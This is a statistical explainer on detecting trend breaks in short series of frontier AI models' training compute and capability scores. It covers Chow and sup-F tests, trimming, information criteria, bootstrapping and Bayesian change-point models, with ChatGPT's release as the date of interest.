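# Detecting trend breaks in short series of frontier AI models

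## What a trend break is, and how few models the evidence rests on

A trend break, or change point, is a date at which the growth rate or level of a series changes. In studies of AI progress, the series usually consists of frontier models, the largest or most capable systems of their time. Analysts plot the computation used to train each model, or its score on a set of tests, against its release date, then check whether two lines fit the data much better than one. If they do, the estimated break is the date at which the first line ends and the second begins.

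The date of most interest here is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the release set off a race among AI companies that sped up progress, as many people suppose, the frontier trends should bend upward at that date or some time after it. The best-known published breaks are at other dates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) places one around 2010 and another in 2015–16. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes a slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in test scores to April 2024. It is hard to tell whether nothing changed in 2022 or the data are too thin to reveal a change.

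### Log scales and growth rates

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A list of notable models from Epoch AI begins in 2010 with a small vision network at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and includes Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶, more than a trillion times as much. On a linear axis tall enough for Grok 4, GPT-4 (March 2023) would be at 4% of the height and GPT-3 (May 2020) at less than 0.1%. Everything before 2023 would lie near the bottom, and growth would seem to take off in the last two or three years. Any steady exponential plotted this way seems to take off shortly before the chart ends, whichever year that is.

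Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. The line bends only when the growth rate changes. "Acceleration" in training compute therefore means growth faster than exponential.

The slope of such a line is a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. People also quote growth as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and for a slope *s* the conversions are:

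- growth factor per year = 10^*s*
- doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / *s*, or about 3.61 / *s*

A slope of *s* = 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, which matches Epoch AI's preferred rate for the largest models since 2018, gives a growth factor of 10^0.62, or about 4.2x a year, and a doubling time of 3.61 / 0.62, or about 5.8 months. Rounding the slope matters, because 0.6 is about 4x a year and 0.7 is about 5x. Doubling the slope squares the growth factor, so a change from 0.62 to 1.24 would raise growth from 4.2x to about 17x a year.

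The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many tests. ECI trends are expressed in points per year, with no logarithm or growth factor. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It grows roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes its logarithm before fitting a trend.

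### Kinks, jumps, smooth curves and outliers

A kink is a break in which the slope changes but the line stays continuous. The standard example is the change in the growth of training compute around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before then, doubling every 21 months, and by about 0.6 afterwards, doubling roughly every six months. They saw no discontinuity at the transition, and their results barely changed when they started the new era in 2012 instead.

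In a jump, the level shifts at once. The same paper describes a group of large-scale models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about a hundred times the compute expected from the existing trend. Compute for these models then grew no faster than for the rest, and possibly slower. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump multiplies all later values by a fixed factor, while the gap opened by a kink keeps widening. The two can also occur together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, immediately scored above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

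Growth can also speed up gradually, with no break date, but a program that fits two straight segments to the smooth curve will still return a date where they meet. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows. A single outlier, one model far above or below the line, can also look like a break if it is near the end of the series or has few other points around it.

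Four large language models show how hard these shapes are to tell apart. The dates and compute estimates come from the Epoch AI list, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1x a year |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5x a year |
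| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x a year |

An analyst who stopped in the spring of 2023 could have reported a kink, with growth tripling around the time of ChatGPT. With Gemini Ultra included, the pattern looks more like a jump at GPT-4, with similar slopes before and after. GPT-4 could also be an outlier that came a little early. A single straight line from the first model to the last has a slope of 4.2x a year and passes reasonably close to GPT-4. Epoch AI did a similar check, extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x and at 5x a year. This gave a range of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and GPT-4 falls in the middle of it.

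The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is rough. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a note in its data, and says the estimate rests on much less information than most others. If the true value is at the low end, compute grew 3.5x a year between PaLM and GPT-4, which would mean there was no trend break. If it is at the high end, compute grew about 21x a year, which would be a very large break.

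Even a much larger dataset can leave it unclear whether a trend has broken. Epoch AI studied notable models, a much larger set than frontier models, and compared a plain exponential with a kinked line, a broken line and a hyperbola (a curve whose growth rate keeps rising). It refitted all four on 1,000 resamples of the data. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the kinked line beat the plain exponential in 42% of the samples, the broken line in 46% and the hyperbola in 24%. The 90% interval for the date of the kink ran from November 2013 to October 2023. Epoch AI kept the plain exponential but said it could not rule out an acceleration.

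### Where the errors come from

Developers often do not report training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 study that started this line of work, used two methods. Where a paper described the model fully, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their theoretical speed. The two methods differed by less than 10% for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, but OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two to three of the true value.

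Recent models are often less well documented than older ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades its records as "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). At growth of 4.2x a year, those factors correspond to about 9, 19 and 29 months of progress. An error of that size in the record of a model near the end of a series can create or remove a break.

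What counts as training can matter even more. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. That implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, perhaps because the larger figure includes the simulated games that produced the training data.

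Independent errors in the compute estimates mostly add scatter and make a break harder to see. A shared bias is more dangerous. If the estimates were too high for all models after some date, for instance because developers had stopped publishing details, the series would show a jump that never happened. Epoch AI assumes in its trend fit that its estimates are unbiased, which cannot be checked from the compute series alone.

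Capability scores are also less certain for early models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. The comparison is less reliable when models have few benchmarks in common with others, as early models do. Epoch AI had to relax its usual minimum number of benchmarks to include models from before 2023, and it advises caution with their scores. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, which is more than two years' progress at the rate of about 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for that period. For Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, the interval is about 7 points wide.

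Time horizons for recent models are uncertain as well. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5, also from November 2025, has a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes.

### How few models there are

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* counts over 3,700 models in its public database as of November 2026, but hardly any of them enter a frontier series. OpenAI's 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months rested on 15 systems, by the count of Sevilla and colleagues. Their own paper covers 121 models but bases its large-scale trend on only 16. A separate fit to models that set a compute record includes seven from 2009 to 2016. The estimated doubling time for those seven is 7.2 months, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months, which corresponds to annual growth of 2x to about 15x.

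In the capability study, Epoch AI started from 149 models and kept the 17 that beat every earlier score. In the published scores, four of these predate ChatGPT (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5), with dates between December 2021 and March 2022. The next record is GPT-4, a year later. A slope for the period before ChatGPT would therefore rest on four models from a span of fourteen weeks, with none from the eight months before the release. Even the dates are open to dispute, since the capability data put GPT-3.5 in March 2022, while Epoch AI's compute list puts it on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out.

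Estimates of compute growth since 2022 are hardly more precise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval corresponds to doubling times from about 20 months, close to the pace before 2010, to 3.4 months, the pace that OpenAI reported for 2012 to 2018. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a sharp acceleration or a sharp slowdown after 2022.

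With so few points, choices an analyst makes before fitting anything can strongly affect the result. Three such choices recur in the published cases. The first is the frontier rule, which decides which models enter the series. One edition of an Epoch AI page includes models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at their release, while another edition includes only the top five. The second is the date window. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, summarised by Sevilla and colleagues, added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, against OpenAI's 3.4 months for the period just before. The third is the treatment of outliers. Including two AlphaGo systems lowers Epoch AI's estimate of recent frontier growth from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

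These choices do not always change the answer. In a separate study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found much the same slopes using the top 5, 10 and 15 models and starting years between 2017 and 2019. Such checks are worth reporting each time because nobody can tell in advance which results depend on these choices.

### Finding a break and explaining it

Even if the data showed a clear break in late 2022 or 2023, its cause would remain uncertain, because several things changed within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, against about 2.5x a year since 2024. It links the surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. Faster growth in training compute might reflect competition, better hardware, or plans companies made before ChatGPT existed. A break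 test cannot separate these explanations because it uses only dates and sizes.

ChatGPT's release would probably have affected training compute only after a delay. GPT-4 appeared three and a half months later, probably too soon for the public reaction to ChatGPT to have influenced GPT-4's size. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a race that began in November 2022 could show up in training compute as late as 2025. A break dated exactly to ChatGPT's release would probably be too early to be an effect of that race.

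The breaks with stronger statistical support have the same problem. Epoch AI suggests that the slowdown around 2018 occurred because developers had been catching up with existing hardware and then needed large dedicated clusters to go further, but it is not confident in this. The acceleration of 2024 coincides with reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more compute used when answering, and written-out reasoning all arrived over the same few months.

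Comparing companies can provide more evidence about the cause of a trend break than dating the break can. Google was an obvious candidate to respond to ChatGPT, and Gemini Ultra was its largest model of the following year. Epoch AI tested whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in Google DeepMind's training compute and found no decisive evidence that it did. The increase was consistent with the company's earlier trend of about 5x a year. This is only weak evidence against the idea that competition had accelerated compute growth by the end of 2023, because the test depends largely on a single model.

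## Piecewise regression and tests for a break at an unknown date

Piecewise regression fits separate straight lines before and after a possible break, and most break tests check whether the improvement over a single line is larger than chance would usually produce. The calculation is simple when the analyst knows the date in advance, but much harder when the analyst has to use the same few points both to estimate the date and to test for the break.

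### The kink and jump models

Let *y* be the quantity of interest on a scale where steady growth is a straight line, such as the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and let *t* be the release date in years. The kink model is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*)

where *T* is the break date. The last term is zero until *T* and then rises by *d* a year, so the slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *d* after it. The jump model adds a step of height *c*:

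*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · 1(*t* > *T*) + *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*)

The term 1(*t* > *T*) equals 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards. Setting *d* = 0 keeps the slope the same on both sides, while leaving *d* free fits two unconnected lines.

For a given *T*, both models are ordinary linear regressions. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Analysts usually estimate *T* with a grid search, fitting the model at many candidate dates and keeping the one with the lowest RSS. The CBU statistics Wiki, a teaching site from a Cambridge brain-research unit, gives an example with ten candidates. A straight line has an RSS of 37.6. The kinked line reduces this to 8.5 at the fifth candidate, compared with 11.6 and 15.1 at the candidates on either side.

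Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate break dates in its study of the ECI. The first version of the analysis made the two lines meet by adjusting the intercept of the second, which fits less well than estimating both lines together. Correcting this moved the best-fitting break date by one day, from 9 to 8 April 2024.

Choosing the wrong one of the two models can do more damage. For example, if nine yearly points have a tenfold jump after the fifth on top of steady growth of 4.2x a year, a kink model with *T* at the fifth point gives growth of 5.2x a year before the break and 7.3x after it, although the growth rate never changed. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014) explains that, in general, holding a coefficient fixed when it really changed can make other coefficients appear to change instead. In Kurozumi's simulations, though, a correct restriction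 raised the chance of detecting a real break by about 5 to 10%.

### Testing a date fixed in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow described a test for a break at a date chosen beforehand. It uses the RSS of the single line (RSS₀) and the RSS of the model with a break (RSS₁):

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / *q*] / [RSS₁ / (*n* − *k*)]

Here *n* is the number of points, *k* is the number of coefficients in the model with a break, and *q* is the number of those coefficients that the single line lacks. Chow's version lets every coefficient change, so *q* = 2 for two unconnected lines. For a kink, *q* = 1 and F is the square of the ratio of *d* to its standard error. If the trend is straight and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F follows a known distribution. An analyst who reports a break only when F exceeds the 5% critical value will then raise a false alarm 5% of the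 time.

Suppose there is one frontier model a year for nine years, compute grows at exactly 4.2x a year, and the analyst has fixed *T* at year 5. If the final model is then made ten times larger than the trend implies, the fitted growth becomes 3.8x a year before the break and 6.4x after it. The outlier in year 9 lowers the estimate for the first four years because the two fitted lines have to meet at year 5.

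F is 2.9 in this case, well below the critical value of 5.99. A bigger outlier would give the same F, because it would enlarge the residuals along with the apparent slope change. An analyst who ran the test would correctly report no break, even though the two growth rates alone would suggest a large acceleration.

With the same nine points, a change in growth must be large to be detected. Suppose the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The standard error of *d* is then 0.3 / √3.89, or 0.15, where 3.89 is the sum of squared residuals from fitting a straight line to max(0, *t* − 5). With nine points and three coefficients, the estimate has to exceed 2.45 standard errors, or 0.37, to count as a break at the 5% level. That means estimated growth must rise from 4.2x to about 9.9x a year. Even if growth really did rise by that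 much, the estimate would fall below the threshold about half the time.

This test could apply to ChatGPT's release, since an outside event fixed the date. But any effect on training compute would have come after an unknown delay. An analyst who tries several delays and reports the best one has searched for the date, so the ordinary critical value no longer applies.

### What the search does to the critical value

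The nine points with the outlier look quite different when *T* can vary:

| Break year | RSS | Growth before | Growth after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.62 | 4.9x | 4.9x | |
| 3 | 0.54 | 3.4x | 5.3x | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 3.6x | 5.7x | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 3.8x | 6.4x | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 3.9x | 7.8x | 5.6 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 4.0x | 11.9x | 14.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.2x | 42x | infinite |

With a break at year 8, the second line is fitted only to the outlier, so it passes exactly through it. If year 8 were excluded, the search would select year 7, where F is also far above 5.99. A single harmless outlier thus produces an estimated near-tripling of the growth rate.

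A crude fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of candidate dates. For the five dates from year 3 to year 7, this raises the critical value of F to 13.7. With a scatter of 0.3, a kink at year 5 would then be significant only if estimated growth rose from 4.2x to about 15x a year.

The outlier produces an F of 14.4, which exceeds even this stricter test's critical value. Correcting for the search does not protect against outliers, because the critical values assume normal errors, and one huge error alongside eight errors of zero is practically impossible under that assumption. If the other eight points had a scatter of 0.3, the outlier would usually not produce a significant result.

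Bonferroni's correction is too strict when there are many candidate dates, since neighbouring dates give nearly the same F. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest test statistic over all candidate dates, but its distribution was then unknown. The usual formulas fail because when there is no break (*d* = 0), every value of *T* gives the same straight line. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution for long series and published simulated critical values. Econometricians call these tests sup-F or sup-Wald tests, where "sup" is short for "supremum", the largest value. The Wald statistic is *q* times F.

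In a correction also titled *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (2003) recalculated the 1993 table with 100,000 simulations per value instead of 10,000. The 1993 values for eight changing coefficients were too small and gave false alarms in about 8.4% of cases instead of 5%. The table below has the corrected 5% values for one and two coefficients, with Kurozumi's values for a linear trend in the last column.

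| Share of the series excluded at each end | One coefficient changes | Two coefficients change | Level and slope of a trend change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (one date, no search) | 3.79 | 5.97 | |
| 45% | 5.65 | 8.25 | |
| 25% | 7.87 | 10.78 | |
| 15% | 8.68 | 11.72 | 12.80 |
| 10% | 9.11 | 12.17 | 13.32 |
| 5% | 9.71 | 12.80 | 13.70 |

Even a search confined to the middle tenth of the series raises the critical value for one coefficient from 3.79 to 5.65.

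Climate researchers face the same problem when weather stations move or change instruments. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (2025) cites an estimate of about six such changes per century at US stations, roughly half of which shift the average reading. If the station's records don't document a change, its date has to be estimated from the temperature series. ETCCDI's *RHTest (0.9)*, a guide to software for finding such shifts, includes a January series with a possible shift in 1933. The F statistic for that shift is 6.6, based on 38 yearly values. If the date had been documented, an F that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But the software found the date by searching the series, which raises the 5% critical value to 11.22, so the shift is not significant.

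Earlier climate studies often missed this. In a 2002 paper, Robert Lund and Jaxk Reeves showed that the two-line methods then in use tended to find too many breaks. The British Antarctic Survey reproduces the paper's abstract on a page about similar software.

### Trending series and simulated critical values

Andrews's critical values do not strictly apply to a growth trend. They assume that the regressors, or explanatory variables, behave in much the same way early and late in the sample, but in a growth trend the explanatory variable is time, which keeps increasing. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the sup-F test to several breaks under the same assumption, which they note "precludes the presence of trending regressors". Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, removed this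 restriction for a single break, and Kurozumi did so for several.

With 15% trimming (excluding the first and last 15% of the series as break dates), the critical value for a change in level and slope is 12.80 with a trend and 11.72 without, so the correction for the trend is moderate. Ignoring the search over break dates is a much bigger mistake, because it would put the critical value at about 6. A kink needs separate critical values because only the slope changes. Doornik (2022) and *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* both develop tests for that case.

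A more worrying problem for AI trends is that the published critical values come from theory for long series. Kurozumi checked them on series of 120 and 300 points, where the sup-Wald test for one break gave false alarms 4.1% and 4.4% of the time. Those rates are reassuring for series of those lengths, but Epoch AI's ECI frontier has only 17 points.

The remedy is to simulate the test under a straight line, using the dates of the actual series:

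1. Fit a straight line and measure the scatter around it.
2. Add random errors of that size to the line, at the same dates, to make thousands of artificial series with no break.
3. Run the whole search on each artificial series, with the same candidate dates and trimming, and record the largest F.
4. Count how often this is at least as large as the F from the real series. That share is the p-value.

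If the errors are independent and normal, the distribution of F does not depend on the true slope or the amount of scatter. The simulation then gives the right critical value for that set of dates, up to simulation error, however short the series is. It can also include the frontier rule, which matters because the highest scores do not scatter around a line as an ordinary sample does. For the ECI, an analyst could simulate scores for all 149 models and keep only the record holders.

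A significant result does not establish that growth changed suddenly. Kurozumi also simulated coefficients that drifted a little at every step, and the break tests often detected the drift when it was large. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show the same for the Nyblom test, which checks whether coefficients are constant without estimating a break date. On simulated data, the statistic was highly significant both for a single shift in slope (14.1) and for a slope that wandered randomly (9.8). It was 0.3 when there was no change.

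### Davies's bound and the precision of the date

The statistician Robert Davies studied the general problem of a parameter that exists only under the alternative hypothesis, in papers of 1977 and 1987. His method gives an approximate upper bound on the p-value without simulation. Let *M* be the largest *t*-statistic for *d* over the candidate dates and *V* the total amount by which the *t*-statistic rises and falls from one date to the next. The one-sided bound is

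*p* ≤ Φ(−*M*) + *V* · exp(−*M*²/2) / √(8π)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the p-value for a known date, and the second is the price of the search. When the *t*-statistic barely changes between candidates, *V* is small and searching costs little.

In the nine-point example, the *t*-statistic rises from 0.95 at year 3 to 3.79 at year 7, so *V* is about 2.85. Doubling Davies's bound to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.001. Bonferroni's method, with the correct *t*-distribution for nine points, gives 0.045. The two differ so much because Davies's formula treats the *t*-statistics as normal, which is reasonable for a hundred points but makes the p-value far too small here.

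Vito Muggeo's "segmented" method of 2003, widely used through a package for the statistical language R, estimates the date of a kink without a grid search. It starts from a guess *T*₀ and uses the approximation

*d* · max(0, *t* − *T*) ≈ *d* · max(0, *t* − *T*₀) − *d*(*T* − *T*₀) · 1(*t* > *T*₀)

The right-hand side is linear in two unknowns, *d* and *g* = *d*(*T* − *T*₀), so an ordinary regression can estimate both. The next guess is *T*₀ + *g*/*d*, and the process repeats until *g* is close to zero. If the kink is small, dividing by *d* makes the steps erratic, and the method can settle on a date that is only a local optimum. It can also return a date for a series with no break, which is why the package includes Davies's test as a separate function.

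The method also gives an approximate standard error for the date, equal to the standard error of *g* divided by the size of *d*. Suppose the nine-point series has a scatter of 0.3 and a kink at year 5 that is just large enough to be significant. The standard error of the kink's date is about 1.2 years, so a 95% interval would span about six years, which is too wide to date the break to the year of ChatGPT's release with any confidence.

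Bai and Perron found that adding points to the two ends of a series does not reduce the error in the date of a jump, counted in observations, because only the points near the jump help to locate it. For a jump of height *c* in an otherwise flat series with independent errors of standard deviation σ, their results imply a 95% interval of about 11σ²/*c*² observations on either side. If σ is 0.3 in log10 units, the interval is about one model on either side for a tenfold jump. For a doubling it is about eleven models on either side, which is wider than a typical frontier series.

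For several breaks, Bai and Perron's method searches every division of the series that leaves a minimum number of points in each segment. It can then test one break against two, two against three, and so on. Few AI series are long enough for this. Fitting three separate lines means estimating eight quantities, six coefficients and two break dates, from perhaps 17 points.

### Trimming

*Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* explains Andrews's result that the usual test statistics grow without limit as a series gets longer if the search includes dates right up to the ends. The paper develops a rescaled test that avoids this problem, but most analysts exclude dates near the ends. According to Kurozumi, they usually trim 5, 10 or 15%, and trimming more generally brings the false-alarm rate closer to its intended level.

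In a short series, excluding a percentage of dates at each end may still allow breaks too close to the ends. Epoch AI limited its ECI search to dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles. With nine yearly points, that rule allows a break as late as year 8.2, which leaves only one model in the second segment, so that segment fits perfectly. Requiring a minimum number of points on each side of the break is safer.

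Epoch AI's study of training compute required at least ten models in each segment, but that was not always enough to determine the later slope. For notable models, the 90% interval for growth after the kink ran from 3.9x to 107,494x a year. Recent models are so numerous that ten can fall within a short period, and a steep line through such a cluster implies an absurd annual growth rate.

Heavier trimming makes a recent break impossible to find. If a series runs from 2018 to the end of 2023 and the analyst excludes 15% of the period at each end, the latest possible break date is early February 2023. This window barely includes ChatGPT's release and excludes any effect that took three months or more to appear.

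### AIC, AICc and BIC

Many analyses of AI trends use AIC or BIC instead of a break test. These are scores for comparing models, and lower is better. For least-squares fits, leaving out constants, they are

- AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*
- BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln(*n*)

The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises extra parameters. AIC is designed to select models that predict new data well. BIC is a Bayesian approximation, and the difference between two BIC scores can be converted into an approximate Bayes factor. Epoch AI counts two parameters for a straight line and four for a line with a kink, which adds the slope change and the date of the kink.

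AIC's penalty is too small when there are few points per parameter. The corrected version is

AICc = AIC + 2*K*(*K* + 1) / (*n* − *K* − 1)

where *K* also counts the variance of the errors as a parameter, making three for the line and five for the kink. Including the variance makes no difference when comparing models by AIC or BIC, but it does for AICc. The table shows the extra penalty for a kink over a straight line.

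| Points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| 17 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 4.4 |

In the nine-point example, adding the kink at year 7 lowers the first term by 11.0. AIC is then 7.0 lower for the kink than for the straight line, and BIC is 6.6 lower. Differences of this size are usually taken as strong evidence for the kink. AICc, however, is 8.2 lower for the straight line.

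None of these formulas properly accounts for the search over break dates. In a long series, an unnecessary ordinary coefficient improves the fit term by about 1 on average, which AIC's penalty of 2 more than offsets. That average requires the parameter to have a true value and the fit to change smoothly around it. When the trend is straight, a break date has no true value, and the search can select whichever date best fits the random errors, so the average improvement can be much larger than 1.

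Kurozumi's critical values imply that AIC would choose a break in well over 10% of long series without one when the break model allows both a jump and a change of slope, which adds three parameters. With 15% trimming, the Wald statistic exceeds 11.07 in 10% of such series. In long series this statistic nearly equals the improvement in the fit term, and AIC's penalty for the three extra parameters is only 6. BIC's penalty is 8.5 for a series of 17 points and would reach the 5% critical value of 12.80 only at about 71 points.

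A standard chi-squared test of the two fits has the same weakness. For notable models, Epoch AI reported a chi-squared p-value of 0.011 for the kink, although the kink's BIC was 6.2 points worse than that of the plain exponential. The p-value is unconvincing because the kink's date came from a search. Epoch AI also compared the two models by cross-validation, which measures how well each predicts points omitted from the fit.

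Simulation can correct for the search here too. An analyst can compute the AIC or BIC difference for each simulated straight-line series and count how often it is at least as large as the difference in the real data.

### Dependent errors

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Neighbouring frontier models often share training methods, hardware and developers, so if one lies above the trend, the next probably will too. A run of such models can look like a kink. As a rough guide, if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further model, 17 models contain about as much information about an average as six independent ones. Standard errors that assume independence are too small in this case, which makes false alarms more common.

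Kurozumi's correction replaces the ordinary error variance with a long-run variance, which also accounts for the correlations between neighbouring errors. The critical values for a linear trend remain valid after this change, at least in long series. With a dozen points, estimates of those correlations are very poor, and the fitted trend absorbs part of the correlation.

The extreme case is a series in which shocks never fade, so that a model far above the trend permanently raises the starting point for later ones. To test for a break, an analyst needs to know whether shocks fade, but an undetected break can make them appear permanent. Kejriwal calls this a circular problem and credits Vogelsang with the first solution, a 2001 test that adjusts to the apparent persistence of the errors. Doornik applies the sup-F test both to the series and to its changes from one observation to the next,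 then takes the larger result. For a short AI series, a more transparent check is to repeat the straight-line simulation with correlations of, for example, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. If a break is significant only at a correlation of 0, the evidence for it is weak.

### Bootstrapping a short dated series

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting a statistical model to many resampled versions of the data. Hinkley, Chapman and Runger were already applying it to breaks in *Change-Point Problems* (1980). In the ordinary version, the analyst draws *n* AI models at random from the original *n*, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each AI model keeps its release date. Epoch AI used this method in its compute and capability studies.

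A resample of nine models contains about six different ones on average, and a resample of 17 contains about eleven. Repeated models fall on the same dates and leave gaps elsewhere. They also have identical errors, which makes the data look more consistent than they are, and the trimming rule may count one model as several points. Because the draws are independent, the resamples do not preserve any dependence between neighbouring errors.

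In the outlier example, about 35% of resamples leave out the final model and show no kink, because every remaining point lies on a straight line. The other 65% contain it at least once. All of the support for an acceleration therefore comes from one model, even though a large share of the resamples may appear to support it.

The percentage of resamples in which a kink has the better AIC or BIC helps show how far the result depends on particular AI models, though leaving out one model at a time shows this more directly. The percentage is not the probability that a break occurred, and 100% minus it is not a p-value, because every resample is drawn from the observed data, including any chance variation that made the trend look bent.

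To measure the false-alarm rate, the analyst has to resample from a series without a break. One way is to keep all the dates, fit a straight line, shuffle or redraw the residuals around it, and repeat the search for a break. This is the straight-line simulation with observed errors instead of normally distributed ones. To get an interval for the break date, the analyst can resample the residuals around the kinked line in the same way. If the errors are dependent, redrawing blocks of neighbouring residuals preserves some of the dependence, but a series of 17 points contains only four separate blocks of four.

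## Bayesian change-point models with a dozen data points

A sup-F test picks the best break date and compensates for the search with a higher critical value. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst instead assigns each possible date a probability, called a prior, before seeing the data, then updates it according to how well a break at that date explains the series. The resulting posterior gives a probability for each date and a probability that no break occurred. With only a dozen models, the choice of priors can determine the answer.

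### Priors, likelihood and posterior

For the kink model, in which the slope changes by *d* at date *T*, the analyst needs a prior for each unknown:

- whether there was a break at all (for instance, even odds)
- the date *T* (for instance, equally likely to be any day in a chosen window)
- the starting level *a*, the starting slope *b* and the slope change *d* (for *d*, usually a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ)
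- the scatter σ around the line (for training compute, perhaps somewhere near a factor of two)

The likelihood is the probability density of the observed values for one particular setting of all these unknowns. With independent normal errors, it is the product of one normal density per AI model. At each date *T*, the analyst averages the likelihood over the priors for *a*, *b*, *d* and σ. Dividing this by the same average for a straight line gives a likelihood ratio *R*(*T*). If *p*(*T*) is the prior probability of each date, then:

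- Bayes factor: *B* = Σ *p*(*T*) · *R*(*T*)
- posterior odds of a break = prior odds × *B*
- posterior probability of date *T*, if there was a break = *p*(*T*) · *R*(*T*) / *B*

Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems*, estimated such posteriors with the Gibbs sampler, which avoids difficult integrals. The sampler starts with a guess for every unknown, then redraws each in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. After many rounds, the share of draws with a break in a given year approximates that year's posterior probability. Their examples include regressions that change at an unknown point, with two lines that need not meet. In *Stagnant*, a worked example for the Bayesian modelling program MultiBUGS, the lines must meet. There, the height of the line at the break correlates so strongly with the break date that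 redrawing the two separately works badly.

With one kink and a dozen points, an analyst can compute *R*(*T*) on a grid of dates instead of running the sampler, much as in the search for the lowest RSS.

### Averaging over dates

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds between a break and no break, and that a break, if there was one, is equally likely to have happened in any of eight years. The likelihood ratios in this example are invented.

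| Year of break | Likelihood ratio | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 2018 | 1 | 6.25% | 2% |
| 2019 | 1 | 6.25% | 2% |
| 2020 | 2 | 6.25% | 4% |
| 2021 | 5 | 6.25% | 11% |
| 2022 | 20 | 6.25% | 44% |
| 2023 | 5 | 6.25% | 11% |
| 2024 | 2 | 6.25% | 4% |
| 2025 | 1 | 6.25% | 2% |

The ratios add up to 37, so the Bayes factor is 37/8, or 4.6. An analyst who used only the ratio for the best year would overstate it as 20. The Bayes factor is lower because the break hypothesis did not specify the year, and a break in most of the years it allowed fits the data little better than a straight line. The probability of a break is now 82%, but the probability of a break in 2022 is still slightly below 50%.

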